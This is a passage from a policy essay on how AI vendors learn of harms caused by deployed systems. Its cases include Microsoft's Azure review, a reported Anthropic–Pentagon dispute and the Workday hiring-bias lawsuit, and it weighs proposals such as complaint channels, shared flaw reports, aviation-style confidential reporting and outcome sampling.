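Lawmakers could instead require companies to report what they *should* have known. This would remove the advantage of not looking, but a court or regulator would have to decide how much checking was reasonable. It would also be hard to blame a small employer for missing a pattern that its own data didn't show. The vendor's duty under Article 72 is more promising because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising harm first. However, the vendor will find the bias in this example only if it asks customers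 for outcomes by group as part of its monitoring plan, and the customers provide them.

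## Harms that vendors learn of from outsiders

Some harm that no customer reports becomes public when a source talks to a journalist or a rejected applicant sues. Outsiders don't need the customer's permission to speak, and they can bring together cases that each customer sees separately. But they usually know only part of what happened, and the vendor may have to check the rest without seeing the customer's data.

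### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In May, Microsoft (2025) responded to press reports that the Israeli military was using its cloud service, Azure, and its AI to target civilians in Gaza. Microsoft and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, read internal documents and found no evidence that the technology had harmed anyone or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Microsoft acknowledged in the same statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. The reviews covered neither, so the finding applied only to the ministry activity that Microsoft could examine.

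On 6 August, The Guardian reported, citing sources, that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls it had collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, because the report had raised "additional and precise allegations".

Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, but the company promises not to open customers' content in this kind of investigation. The investigators therefore examined Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and employees' messages, without listening to any recordings.

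On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that these records supported elements of The Guardian's reporting. They contained information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some storage and AI services. Smith thanked The Guardian and explained that some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

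Privacy doesn't fully explain why the first review found nothing, since the second kept the same promise. The first was mainly about whether the technology had been used to target or harm people, while the second was about stored phone calls. But the first had also concluded that the ministry was complying with Microsoft's terms. Some of the relevant records probably existed in May, and investigators who know which unit, service and type of data to look for are much more likely to notice an unusual amount of storage.

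The business records could show that the ministry was storing a lot of data, but not what was in it. Microsoft acted on this indirect evidence and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was legitimate.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the final report on the case, says that Covington's factual findings did not change after September. It also mentions press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. If the ministry moved it, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, but the people whose calls were recorded gained little, and the new provider would have to find out about the surveillance on its own.

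The report lists five follow-up steps. Microsoft is strengthening its checks before signing contracts for national security work, and reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. It will periodically review its rules on acceptable use as circumstances change, for example when a project grows or a war begins. It is giving employees more guidance on those rules and has added a way for them to raise concerns.

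The second step may matter more than it appears to, because an employee with a foreign security clearance might learn what a customer is doing and be legally unable to tell managers in another country. Microsoft does not give this as its reason, and says only that employees need to understand how to work within the clearance rules.

The new reporting route, "Trusted Technology Review", is a section of Microsoft's internal integrity portal. Any employee who suspects that a use of the company's technology breaks its policies can report it there, anonymously if they prefer. This could produce useful warnings from engineers and sales staff who work closely with a customer, but none of the five steps creates a reporting route for people such as the Palestinians whose calls were allegedly recorded. Microsoft says that it consults vulnerable groups or their representatives as part of its wider human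 rights work, including through interviews and focus groups. But Microsoft chooses whom to consult, and people under secret surveillance are unlikely to know that they have anything to report.

### The cost of asking a customer

Microsoft investigated after a newspaper published the allegations. A vendor that hears of a possible problem earlier can ask its customer about it, but a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 suggests that just asking can have serious consequences for the vendor.

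In January, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* reported, citing two sources, that the military had used Anthropic's model Claude during the operation. Axios could not confirm what Claude did. Anthropic's models were available on the Pentagon's classified systems partly through Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for governments. Palantir was therefore between Anthropic and the people using the model.

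The parties disagree about what happened next. In *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether Claude had been used in the raid. The official said the Anthropic executive asked in a way that implied the company might disapprove because people had been shot. Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, reports that the exchange took place at one of the two companies' regular check-ins. A senior defence official told Albergotti that the Palantir executive was alarmed and reported the conversation to the Pentagon.

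Anthropic called this account false. It said it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, and that its conversations with partners, including Palantir, had been routine and strictly technical. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with the company's usage policy. Axios doesn't explain the basis for this confidence. If Anthropic had not asked about particular operations, it must have relied on something else, such as general assurances or technical monitoring.

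By mid-February, officials were threatening to end Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million. They also talked about treating its models as a "supply chain risk", which could have led the Pentagon to bar contractors such as Palantir from using them. Albergotti pointed out that a formal designation might also deter private customers as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. At the end of the month, the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk.

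The alleged question was not the only cause. The Pentagon and Anthropic had been negotiating for months because the Pentagon wanted to use AI models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Still, several people briefed on the matter told Albergotti that the exchange with Palantir led to the rupture.

According to Albergotti, Pentagon planners feared that they might come to depend on software from a company like Palantir and discover during an operation that a supplier's rules prevented them from using it. Albergotti thinks technology companies have become too concerned with how governments use their products, and contrasts them with a fighter jet maker, which tells the air force that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain force but doesn't demand a promise that no pilot will exceed it.

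This comparison works better for malfunctions than for misuse. A jet maker, too, needs to hear about crashes from its customers to correct its estimate of the safe limit. The comparison still helps explain why a question about use can sound like a threat. A vendor that asks "did you use our product for this?" may be deciding whether to withdraw the product.

Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable questions about compliance. The dispute suggests that this right to ask is much less useful when the customer is powerful and the question concerns one sensitive event. If the officials' account is correct, Anthropic's question helped start a damaging dispute with a major customer. If Anthropic's account is correct, it avoided the subject, and the belief that it had asked was enough to cause trouble. A small employer could not threaten a vendor this way, but a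 hospital chain or bank that accounts for a large share of the vendor's sales might. Vendors could reduce the risk by asking every customer the same questions on a fixed schedule, so that no customer would take them as an accusation.

### How a lawsuit can reach the vendor

A person affected by an AI system can also sue to make a vendor answer questions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. According to an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening features, and been rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly arrived within hours, according to Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The speed made the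 plaintiffs suspect that no person had read the applications.

American employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday was not the employer. Mobley first argued that Workday was an "employment agency", but the court dismissed that claim in January 2024 and let him try again. He then argued that Workday acted as the employers' *agent*, doing part of their job on their behalf. In July 2024 the court accepted this theory as a possible basis for liability, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

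The ruling depended on what the software was alleged to do. According to Proskauer, another law firm, the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage". Before the hearing, the judge had asked the parties whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a tool that rejected everyone who had attended a historically Black college, a question that Workforce Bulletin quotes. An employer that didn't know about the rule could say it hadn't meant to discriminate, and without the agent theory the vendor could say it hadn't hired anyone.

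The court rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. It allowed a claim of *disparate impact*, which concerns practices that appear neutral but disadvantage a protected group more than others. Applicants bringing this type of claim don't have to show that anyone meant to discriminate, so it suits the faults that vendors are least likely to hear about.

The agent theory lets an applicant go directly to the company that can repair the tool, instead of hoping the employer will forward a complaint. But it probably wouldn't cover every company in the chain. If a hiring vendor built its tool on another company's language model, an applicant would find it harder to argue that the model's developer was also the employer's agent, because the employer would have delegated the screening to the vendor.

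### What the court could make Workday disclose

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, a process called discovery. Discovery can reveal facts that none of the routes described so far would. It also forces at least the vendor's lawyers to look at the company's records. The results in *Mobley* have been mixed.

| Evidence | What happened | What it could reveal |
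|---|---|---|
| List of customers | Plaintiffs received one in October 2025 | Which employers to ask for data |
| Applicants' data | Court refused to make Workday produce it | Whether the tools passed some groups less often |
| Workday's bias tests | Protected as legal advice | Whether Workday had found disparities |
| Workday's own workforce reports | Court ordered Workday to produce them | The make-up of a workforce hired with the same tools |

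Applicants often can't tell which employers have turned on an AI feature, so the plaintiffs in Mobley's lawsuit against Workday proposed letting people choose from a list of all Workday's customers. Workday objected that this would harm its customers and its competitive position, and Judge Rita Lin accepted that publishing the full list could do harm. Livermore Vine (2025) reported that she ordered Workday to list the customers using HiredScore, AI software that Workday had acquired after Mobley sued. According to HR Dive, the list of employers that had turned on AI features was to go to an independent administrator, who would use it to check who was eligible to join the case.

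In the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin noted that the plaintiffs' lawyers had received a customer list on 7 October 2025 but had not demanded documents from a single employer by January. She referred to evidence that they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. Discovery produces information only if someone has the time, money and skill to pursue it, and here the opposing party was a large company.

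The most important ruling, on 29 May 2026, concerned applicants' data, which the plaintiffs needed to compare how the tools treated different groups. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains that Workday's standard contract makes each customer the owner of its own content, and that Workday stores each customer's data separately. The court concluded that Workday did not legally control the data, even though the data was on its systems. When the plaintiffs demanded the data from employers, some had told them to get it from Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to find a solution together.

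The plaintiffs also asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the results. Workday said that its lawyers had selected the data and that the tests were done to provide legal advice, not for a business purpose. Workday had told the public in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, but the court held that this didn't oblige the company to reveal the results.

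Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing in the same way. This gives a vendor some reason to test, because it can learn about a problem without having to give the evidence to the people suing it. But it could also keep the results from the engineers who would have to correct the tool, because a company that used the tests for ordinary product development might find it harder to persuade a court that they were only for legal advice. The ruling doesn't forbid using the tests that way, and a lawyer can still tell managers to change the product.

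Workday does have to hand over reports on its own workforce. American employers above a certain size file figures on their employees by race, sex and job type, and federal contractors have had to keep further records. Because Workday uses its own tools to hire, the court thought these documents were relevant to whether Workday knew of possible disparities. They are a poor substitute for data on applicants because they leave out the people Workday rejected.

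### Where the Workday case stands

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The company denies wrongdoing and told Fortune (2025) that its tools do not make hiring decisions, that they look only at qualifications, and that customers keep "full control and human oversight".

In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed people over 40 to join an age-discrimination claim against Workday. In June 2026, it let some claims under California law go ahead, partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from that state, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Workday then failed to get permission for an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. On 14 September, the plaintiffs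 asked to represent much larger groups of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's reply of 10 November. Workday wants the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It says that for most of them "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications. It also argues that two companies built the three features in dispute, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that recruiters choose whom to reject. Judge Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

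One of Workday's arguments shows how little applicants can learn from their own experience. The plaintiffs described applying to 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and to nearly 500 that had not. Workday says they reported the same results from both groups, either a rejection or silence. This is a reasonable objection to treating their accounts as proof that the AI caused the rejections. But it doesn't show that the AI was fair, because that would require comparing how often similar applicants succeeded with and without it.

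The size of the market makes individual rejections even less informative. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is roughly one offer for every 13 applications, so most applications would be rejected even if every tool worked perfectly.

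Statistical analysis could show more, but the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says this was because the data obtained in discovery doesn't include applicants' ages. The expert also declined to give an opinion on what caused the outcomes. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, Workday has learned from the case that thousands of people believe its software may have harmed them, but it hasn't been established publicly whether the software did.

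### Public incident databases

A public database could let every vendor learn from a lawsuit or newspaper investigation that would otherwise reach only one. The databases described earlier depend heavily on a few contributors and on English-language press coverage. They also differ in how they turn news into records.

The AI Incident Database uses human editors. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 148 new incidents between May and July 2026, or about 49 a month. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automated and was adding an average of about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Automation lets the OECD cover far more news, but it can make one event look like several.

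The Workday lawsuit, for example, has at least three entries in the OECD's monitor (*Workday Faces Lawsuits Over AI-Powered Discriminatory Hiring Practices*, 2025; *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Discrimination*, 2025; and *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination in Job Screening*, 2026). The earliest justifies its classification by stating that Workday's tools "have caused harm", and the latest says that a judge "largely upheld claims" that the system broke the law. The judge had only allowed the claims to continue. The OECD labels its summaries as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat them as its official view, but a vendor could still use these mistakes to dismiss the database.

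The AI Incident Database does not systematically record failures that companies discovered and dealt with internally, as Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) note in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. Incidents that are recorded may still be hard to trace to a company. Of the 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to July 2026, 398 named only individuals or unspecified actors, and in another 400 the researchers couldn't link an organisation to a particular company with enough confidence. The researchers were looking for owners listed on American stock exchanges, so a vendor might still recognise its own product in some of these entries. But customers often don't name the vendor that supplied the product, and journalists may not know to ask who it was.

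Companies can also share information about AI incidents in confidence, through a site that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, opened in April 2025. The site concentrates on malicious acts such as tampering with a model or cloning a voice. Companies have much more reason to warn others about attackers than to describe how their own software treated job applicants.

There is little evidence that vendors respond to database entries. Richards and colleagues found few entries with any recorded response, though a company could repair a fault without saying so. Companies sometimes react to the events themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues mention that the self-driving car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and that Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. They attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts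 or the press. In both examples, the company responsible was also easy to identify because its name was on the car or the app.

### What companies tell investors

Securities filings are another way to check whether companies acknowledge harm. Companies with shares listed in the United States must tell investors about *material* risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Companies can be sued over misleading statements, so they have reason to write their filings carefully.

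Two studies published within weeks of each other compared these filings with incident databases. Chincholikar and Chawla, whose study appeared in October 2026, found that companies specifically disclosed only four of 307 incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues, who released a larger study in November, cite that result as 1.3 percent. Their own count was 33 of 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 percent.

Chincholikar and Chawla searched each company's filings from the 12 months after an incident. Besides the four specific disclosures, they found three cases in which a company mentioned a legal consequence, such as an investigation, without identifying the incident behind it. In 278 cases the filings contained only general warnings about AI, and in 22 they contained nothing related. Only 84 of the general warnings covered both the technology and the kind of harm involved.

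Companies were more likely to mention incidents in their filings when the incidents had cost them money or led to formal legal action. Zillow, the property website, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise. The researchers found no sign that companies disclosed more severe incidents more often, but with only seven substantive disclosures, they could have detected only a very strong tendency. They also stress that a missing disclosure doesn't mean a company broke the law, since an incident can seriously harm people while barely affecting a large company's profits.

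Allmendinger and colleagues found that for half the incidents, the company's filings had not warned about the type of harm that occurred, either before the incident or in the next regular filing. The filings covered the relevant type for 67 percent of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Discrimination was in between. When companies had not warned about it before an incident, they did so afterwards in only one of 82 cases.

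The counts are generous, because a broad sentence about biased AI could be treated as a warning about a particular hiring tool. Language models did most of the classification, although human coders who checked samples largely agreed with the results. The sample leaves out companies that were private during the period, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

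Neither study measures what vendors learn, because a company can know about an incident, investigate it and repair the fault without telling investors. The filings do show that a vendor is unlikely to learn much from what its customers publish. Companies that had provided the AI system involved in an incident had already warned of that type of harm in their filings 58 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for companies that had only used a system somebody else provided, as an employer does with a screening tool.

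## Proposals to bring harm reports to vendors

Researchers, international bodies and AI companies have proposed more direct ways for vendors to learn about harm. Four of the proposals would work roughly as follows for a CV-screening tool.

| Proposal | Who reports | What the report contains | Who receives it | What must follow | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint channel | The rejected applicant | The decision and what seems wrong with it | The vendor | A reply, and a search for patterns | Yes, in other industries, with mixed results |
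| Shared flaw report | A researcher, user or customer | The system, its version and how to reproduce the fault | Every vendor that may have the fault | Nothing compulsory so far | Vendors have their own programmes; a shared form exists |
| Confidential incident sharing | Employees or companies | What happened, without names | A neutral body | A warning to those who can act | For 50 years in aviation; in AI, mostly for security |
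| Outcome sampling | The employer | Results of a second look at a few rejections | The vendor, as totals | An investigation if the totals look wrong | Something similar in a hospital system |

### Letting applicants complain to the vendor

Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should set up or join a *grievance mechanism*, a way to complain without going to court. People whom a company may harm should be able to use it without first trying another route or having to allege a human rights abuse. A rejected job applicant could therefore write to the software vendor without first persuading the employer to open a support ticket.

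The Guiding Principles set eight criteria for judging such a channel. For a hiring-software vendor, they might mean the following:

| Criterion | What the vendor would have to do |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | Earn applicants' trust, and keep its sales staff from interfering |
| Accessible | Make sure applicants know about the channel and can use it without cost or fear of reprisal |
| Predictable | Publish the steps and the likely time for each |
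| Equitable | Give applicants the information they need, such as the text the parser took from their CV |
| Transparent | Keep applicants informed, and publish figures on how complaints end |
| Rights-compatible | Check that outcomes respect human rights, even if the applicant never mentions them |
| A source of continuous learning | Look for patterns in complaints and change the product |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | Consult applicants on the design, and leave disputes it cannot settle to an independent party |

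Accessibility is the hardest of these for a vendor to achieve, because most applicants have never heard of the vendor. A United Nations working group concluded in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) that people can obtain a remedy only if someone tells them about the AI system, both before and after its use. To complain to the vendor, they also need to know the vendor's name. A rejection letter could include the names of the tool and the vendor, and a reference number that lets the vendor find the application.

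Governments have made more progress with disclosure than private employers have. The Netherlands set up a public register of government algorithms in 2022, and CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* reports that the UN's human rights office wants other governments to have one. If such a register named suppliers, a family that was refused housing could look up whose software the city had used, but people applying to a private employer would still depend on the letter.

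In the worked example, 20 wrongly rejected applicants complained to the employers, who passed on two of the complaints. If all 20 wrote directly to the vendor, it would receive ten times as many valid complaints. If the letter also led half of the wronged applicants, instead of a quarter, to suspect an error, the vendor would receive 40 complaints.

### Too many complaints, and false ones

One objection is that unfounded complaints would come through the same channel. The vendor in the example would receive 100 of them along with the 20 valid ones. Five out of six complaints would still be unfounded, and its staff would have 120 to read instead of 12.

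Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose that organisations collect individual reports about an AI system and analyse them together. Many similar reports may point to a fault that might not be clear from one.

Suppose a tenth of all applicants use two-column CVs, and the fault affects only them. Among the original 12 complaints, about three would involve two-column CVs: the two valid ones and one of the ten unfounded ones. Chance alone would produce three or more about one time in nine, so the vendor would have little reason to investigate. Among 120 complaints, about 30 would involve two-column CVs. Chance alone would produce about 12, and almost never as many as 30. If the vendor recorded the layout of each CV, it could find the fault without deciding which complaints were valid.

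American health agencies use the same approach in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). They look for illnesses that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. A report does not have to prove that the vaccine caused the illness. Researchers used VAERS data to help establish that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination mainly affected younger men.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Customers get an answer, and academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no new law or enforcement action that came from those patterns. A vendor of AI hiring tools would need to reply to individual applicants and also look for patterns across their complaints.

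Patterns in complaints can also mislead. If designers favour two-column CVs and complain more readily than accountants, two-column CVs will be over-represented among complaints even if the parser reads them correctly. Dai and colleagues treat uneven reporting as a central problem and suggest checking a subset of reports or allowing for a range of reporting rates. Running the same CV through the parser in both layouts is an easier check.

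The United Nations human rights office found in 2020 that few grievance mechanisms run by companies or other non-state bodies worked as intended. The UN working group's example for AI is the consulting firm Accenture, which gives its staff and other stakeholders a procedure for raising concerns about its use of AI. That procedure is more like an employer's channel than a software supplier's.

How much a company owes a complainant may depend on its part in the harm. *Access to remedy and the technology sector*, from the UN human rights office's B-Tech project, distinguishes companies that cause harm, contribute to it or are only directly linked to it. A vendor whose résumé parser deletes past jobs has a strong duty to help remedy the harm. The cloud company that hosts the parser may only be linked to the harm, but it could still forward a complaint.

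### One flaw report for every vendor

An applicant sees only their own rejection, but a researcher can test a tool by submitting the same CV in different layouts. If the CV scores 78 when laid out in one column and 62 in two, the researcher has good evidence of a fault, even if none of the 400 wronged applicants suspects anything.

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and others proposed letting people who find such faults file a standard *flaw report* with legal protection, and sending the report to every vendor whose system may have the same fault. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues followed up in 2026 with *FLARE-AI*, which describes a reporting form that could do this. They compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

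Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already accept reports of security vulnerabilities from outsiders. Anthropic uses HackerOne and OpenAI uses Bugcrowd, two services that manage such reports, while Google runs its own programme. OpenAI also has a separate form for harmful content. A researcher who finds that a model scores women with career breaks too low might reasonably conclude that none of these channels is meant for that kind of finding.

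Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The number of fields ranged from seven on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on one run by MITRE. They also found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same fault. A researcher who wants to warn five companies may therefore have to fill in five different forms.

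On the FLARE-AI reporting form, the reporter first answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence could be a crime. Otherwise, the reporter has to complete only six of up to 30 fields. The reporter then gets a list of suggested recipients and chooses which of them should get the report. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

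The form also collects details that would help developers reproduce a fault. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Of these details, most existing forms collect only the model's name.

In the worked example, a single flaw report could avoid all three losses, because it would not depend on applicants suspecting an error or complaining, or on employers forwarding anything. It could also reach other hiring-software companies that use the same parser. However, the researcher would first need access to the tool, and usually only employers see the scores.

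Researchers could get around this by applying for jobs with invented CVs, but they might break the vendor's terms and would waste recruiters' time. The vendor could protect them with a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith and follow certain rules. Longpre and colleagues consider such protection essential, but accept that a reporting form cannot settle questions about researchers' liability. Even with this promise, an employer could object to the fake applications. It would be simpler for the vendor to give researchers a test account with an imaginary employer.

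If a widely distributed report leaked, attackers could exploit a security flaw before every recipient had repaired it. That danger is much smaller for ordinary faults, such as a parser that loses jobs, so vendors could share reports of those quickly and keep stricter rules for security flaws.

FLARE-AI has had only limited testing so far. Security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found, and the designers removed some confusing terms and added missing options. The designers have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also leave for future work flaws that spread through AI supply chains, such as when one company's product depends on another's API. A hiring tool that inherits a fault from a language model is one such case, so the form would need further development to route these reports reliably.

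### Why pilots report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that the airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling others. The 50 employers in the worked example are in a similar position, because each could learn something that would help the others.

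The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and hazards to it in confidence. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter for details. NASA then removes anything that could identify the reporter and destroys the original report.

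If a report reveals a hazard, NASA warns an organisation that can correct it, though NASA cannot order a correction. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* cites Los Angeles airport, which agreed in 2023 to enlarge and move a painted X after a warning that pilots might misread the markings. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000.

The FAA will not fine people or suspend their licences for an unintentional rule violation if they reported it to NASA within ten days and had no violation established against them in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation, and the protection excludes crimes, accidents and cases that show a lack of competence.

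Reporters also have reason to trust NASA, which neither employs nor punishes them. NASA said in a filing that this independence keeps reports coming in steadily. According to a NASA presentation, the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

### Whether aviation's conditions hold for AI

Several proposals would adapt the aviation model to AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) supports separating reports from liability and keeping operators, regulators and investigators independent of one another. It warns that otherwise companies may suppress reports and regulators may politicise them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a dedicated body through which AI companies could share incidents without exposing secrets about their models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses a system that would take reports from developers and downstream users, and mentions confidentiality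 as an incentive.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) examined two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and found that both relied on volunteers and offered them no incentives.

The aviation bargain would be hard to copy for hiring. A promise not to suspend a pilot's licence is a strong incentive to report, but recruiters have no such licence to lose. Employers mainly fear discrimination suits from rejected applicants, which a regulator cannot prevent by promising not to impose a fine. Pilots also tend to know when they have flown too low, whereas recruiters may not know that anything went wrong. Employers also have less personal reason to prevent a repeat, since another unfair rejection does them little harm, while another crash could kill the pilot.

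The model suits people inside companies better. NASA takes reports from individual pilots and mechanics without needing their airlines' approval, while many AI proposals expect companies to report on themselves. An engineer who knows about a fault but fears a manager's reaction is in much the same position as a mechanic. Fujitsu's support specialists knew they were changing branch accounts without telling sub-postmasters, and an independent, confidential channel might have revealed this years before the court case did.

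European aviation law uses both compulsory and voluntary reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes how the law requires identifying details to be removed and generally protects people from punishment for honest mistakes, and it suggests a similar approach for the EU's statutory reports on AI incidents. Compulsory reports could then cover obvious, serious harm, while voluntary reports could cover faults that employees notice earlier.

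In the worked example, confidential sharing would mainly reduce the number of complaints lost between employer and vendor. If a promise of secrecy persuaded half the employers to forward all their complaints, while the rest continued to forward a tenth, the vendor would receive 11 valid complaints instead of two. Other vendors could also hear about the fault. But removing the employer's name and the software version might make the fault impossible to reproduce. NASA's practice of phoning people who file reports before it destroys their details is a sensible answer, though it requires analysts who know what to ask.

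*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers are well placed to run the scheme because they can collect detailed information from many companies. It cites the Closed Claims Program in anaesthesiology, which uses insurers' data to improve safety. But insurers hear mostly about harm that leads to a claim, and few of the 400 applicants would make one. A company might also worry that an honest report would raise its premium. A neutral body is probably better for early warnings, and insurers could add what they learn from lawsuits.

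### Sampling outcomes

All the routes described so far depend on somebody noticing a problem. *Outcome sampling* would instead have customers check a few cases at regular intervals, whether or not anyone had complained, and send the results to the vendor.

Overturned decisions are the easiest results to send back to the vendor, because the employer already knows about them. If an applicant wins an appeal, the employer could tell the vendor the type of error without sending the CV. In the worked example, the vendor could learn of at most the 20 cases in which a wronged applicant complained. This would help only with the last loss, and only if the employer recognised the mistake.

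A random sample can reach people who never complain. Each employer in the example rejects 408 applicants. Suppose it picks 20 of them at random and asks a recruiter to read the original CVs without seeing the scores. At five minutes each, this takes an hour and 40 minutes per employer. Across 50 employers, the 1,000 checks would include about 20 wrongful rejections:

1,000 × 400 ÷ 20,400 ≈ 19.6.

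Recruiters would miss some of these. If they recognised half, and wrongly objected to 1 percent of the 980 correct rejections, the vendor would receive about 20 reports, half of them valid. That is much better than in the original example, where two of the 12 reports are valid.

A second opinion on a CV does not prove that the applicant could do the job. Employers could get better evidence by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants whom the tool ranked low, but interviews take far longer than five minutes. A sample of rejections also can't show whether the tool favors men or women, so the vendor would still need selection rates for each group.

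### How to protect the sample

Employers might object that even a total can reveal something about an applicant. If only one person with a rare qualification applied, a report of one mistaken rejection in that category would identify them. Employers can reduce this risk by adding random noise to the totals they send and keeping the CVs themselves. Customers keep monitoring data in the same way under OpenAI's and Anthropic's new systems.

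The amount of noise matters. In a common form of differential privacy, with a moderately strong setting, each employer would add a random number with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to its count. The vendor adds up 50 noisy counts, and the combined error has a standard deviation of

1.4 × √50 ≈ 10.

That is a large error when the expected total is only about 20. If an intermediary added up the true counts and then added noise once, the standard deviation would be only 1.4, and the fault would be easy to see. But employers would have to trust the intermediary or use software that can calculate a total without revealing the separate counts.

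A harm report that lists "CV layout" as the cause helps an engineer more than one that lists only "error", but more detailed categories contain fewer cases. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that rare combinations may identify someone or disappear in the noise. A vendor could begin with a few broad categories and ask employers to investigate any that look unusual.

The closest working example that Dai and colleagues describe comes from a hospital system that uses AI to write notes of medical appointments. Clinicians can comment on mistakes, and the hospital system also has the AI's drafts and the clinicians' edits. It can use these to look for recurring errors, such as mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule, and report them to the software's vendor.

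This works partly because clinicians correct the notes as part of their job, so the hospital gets a record of errors with little extra effort. In hiring, nobody routinely corrects a rejection. Dai and colleagues also found that some clinicians gave more feedback than others, so their comments are not a random sample. The hospital example shows that a customer can collect useful results for a vendor, but there is no comparable evidence yet for hiring.

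### From a report to a remedy

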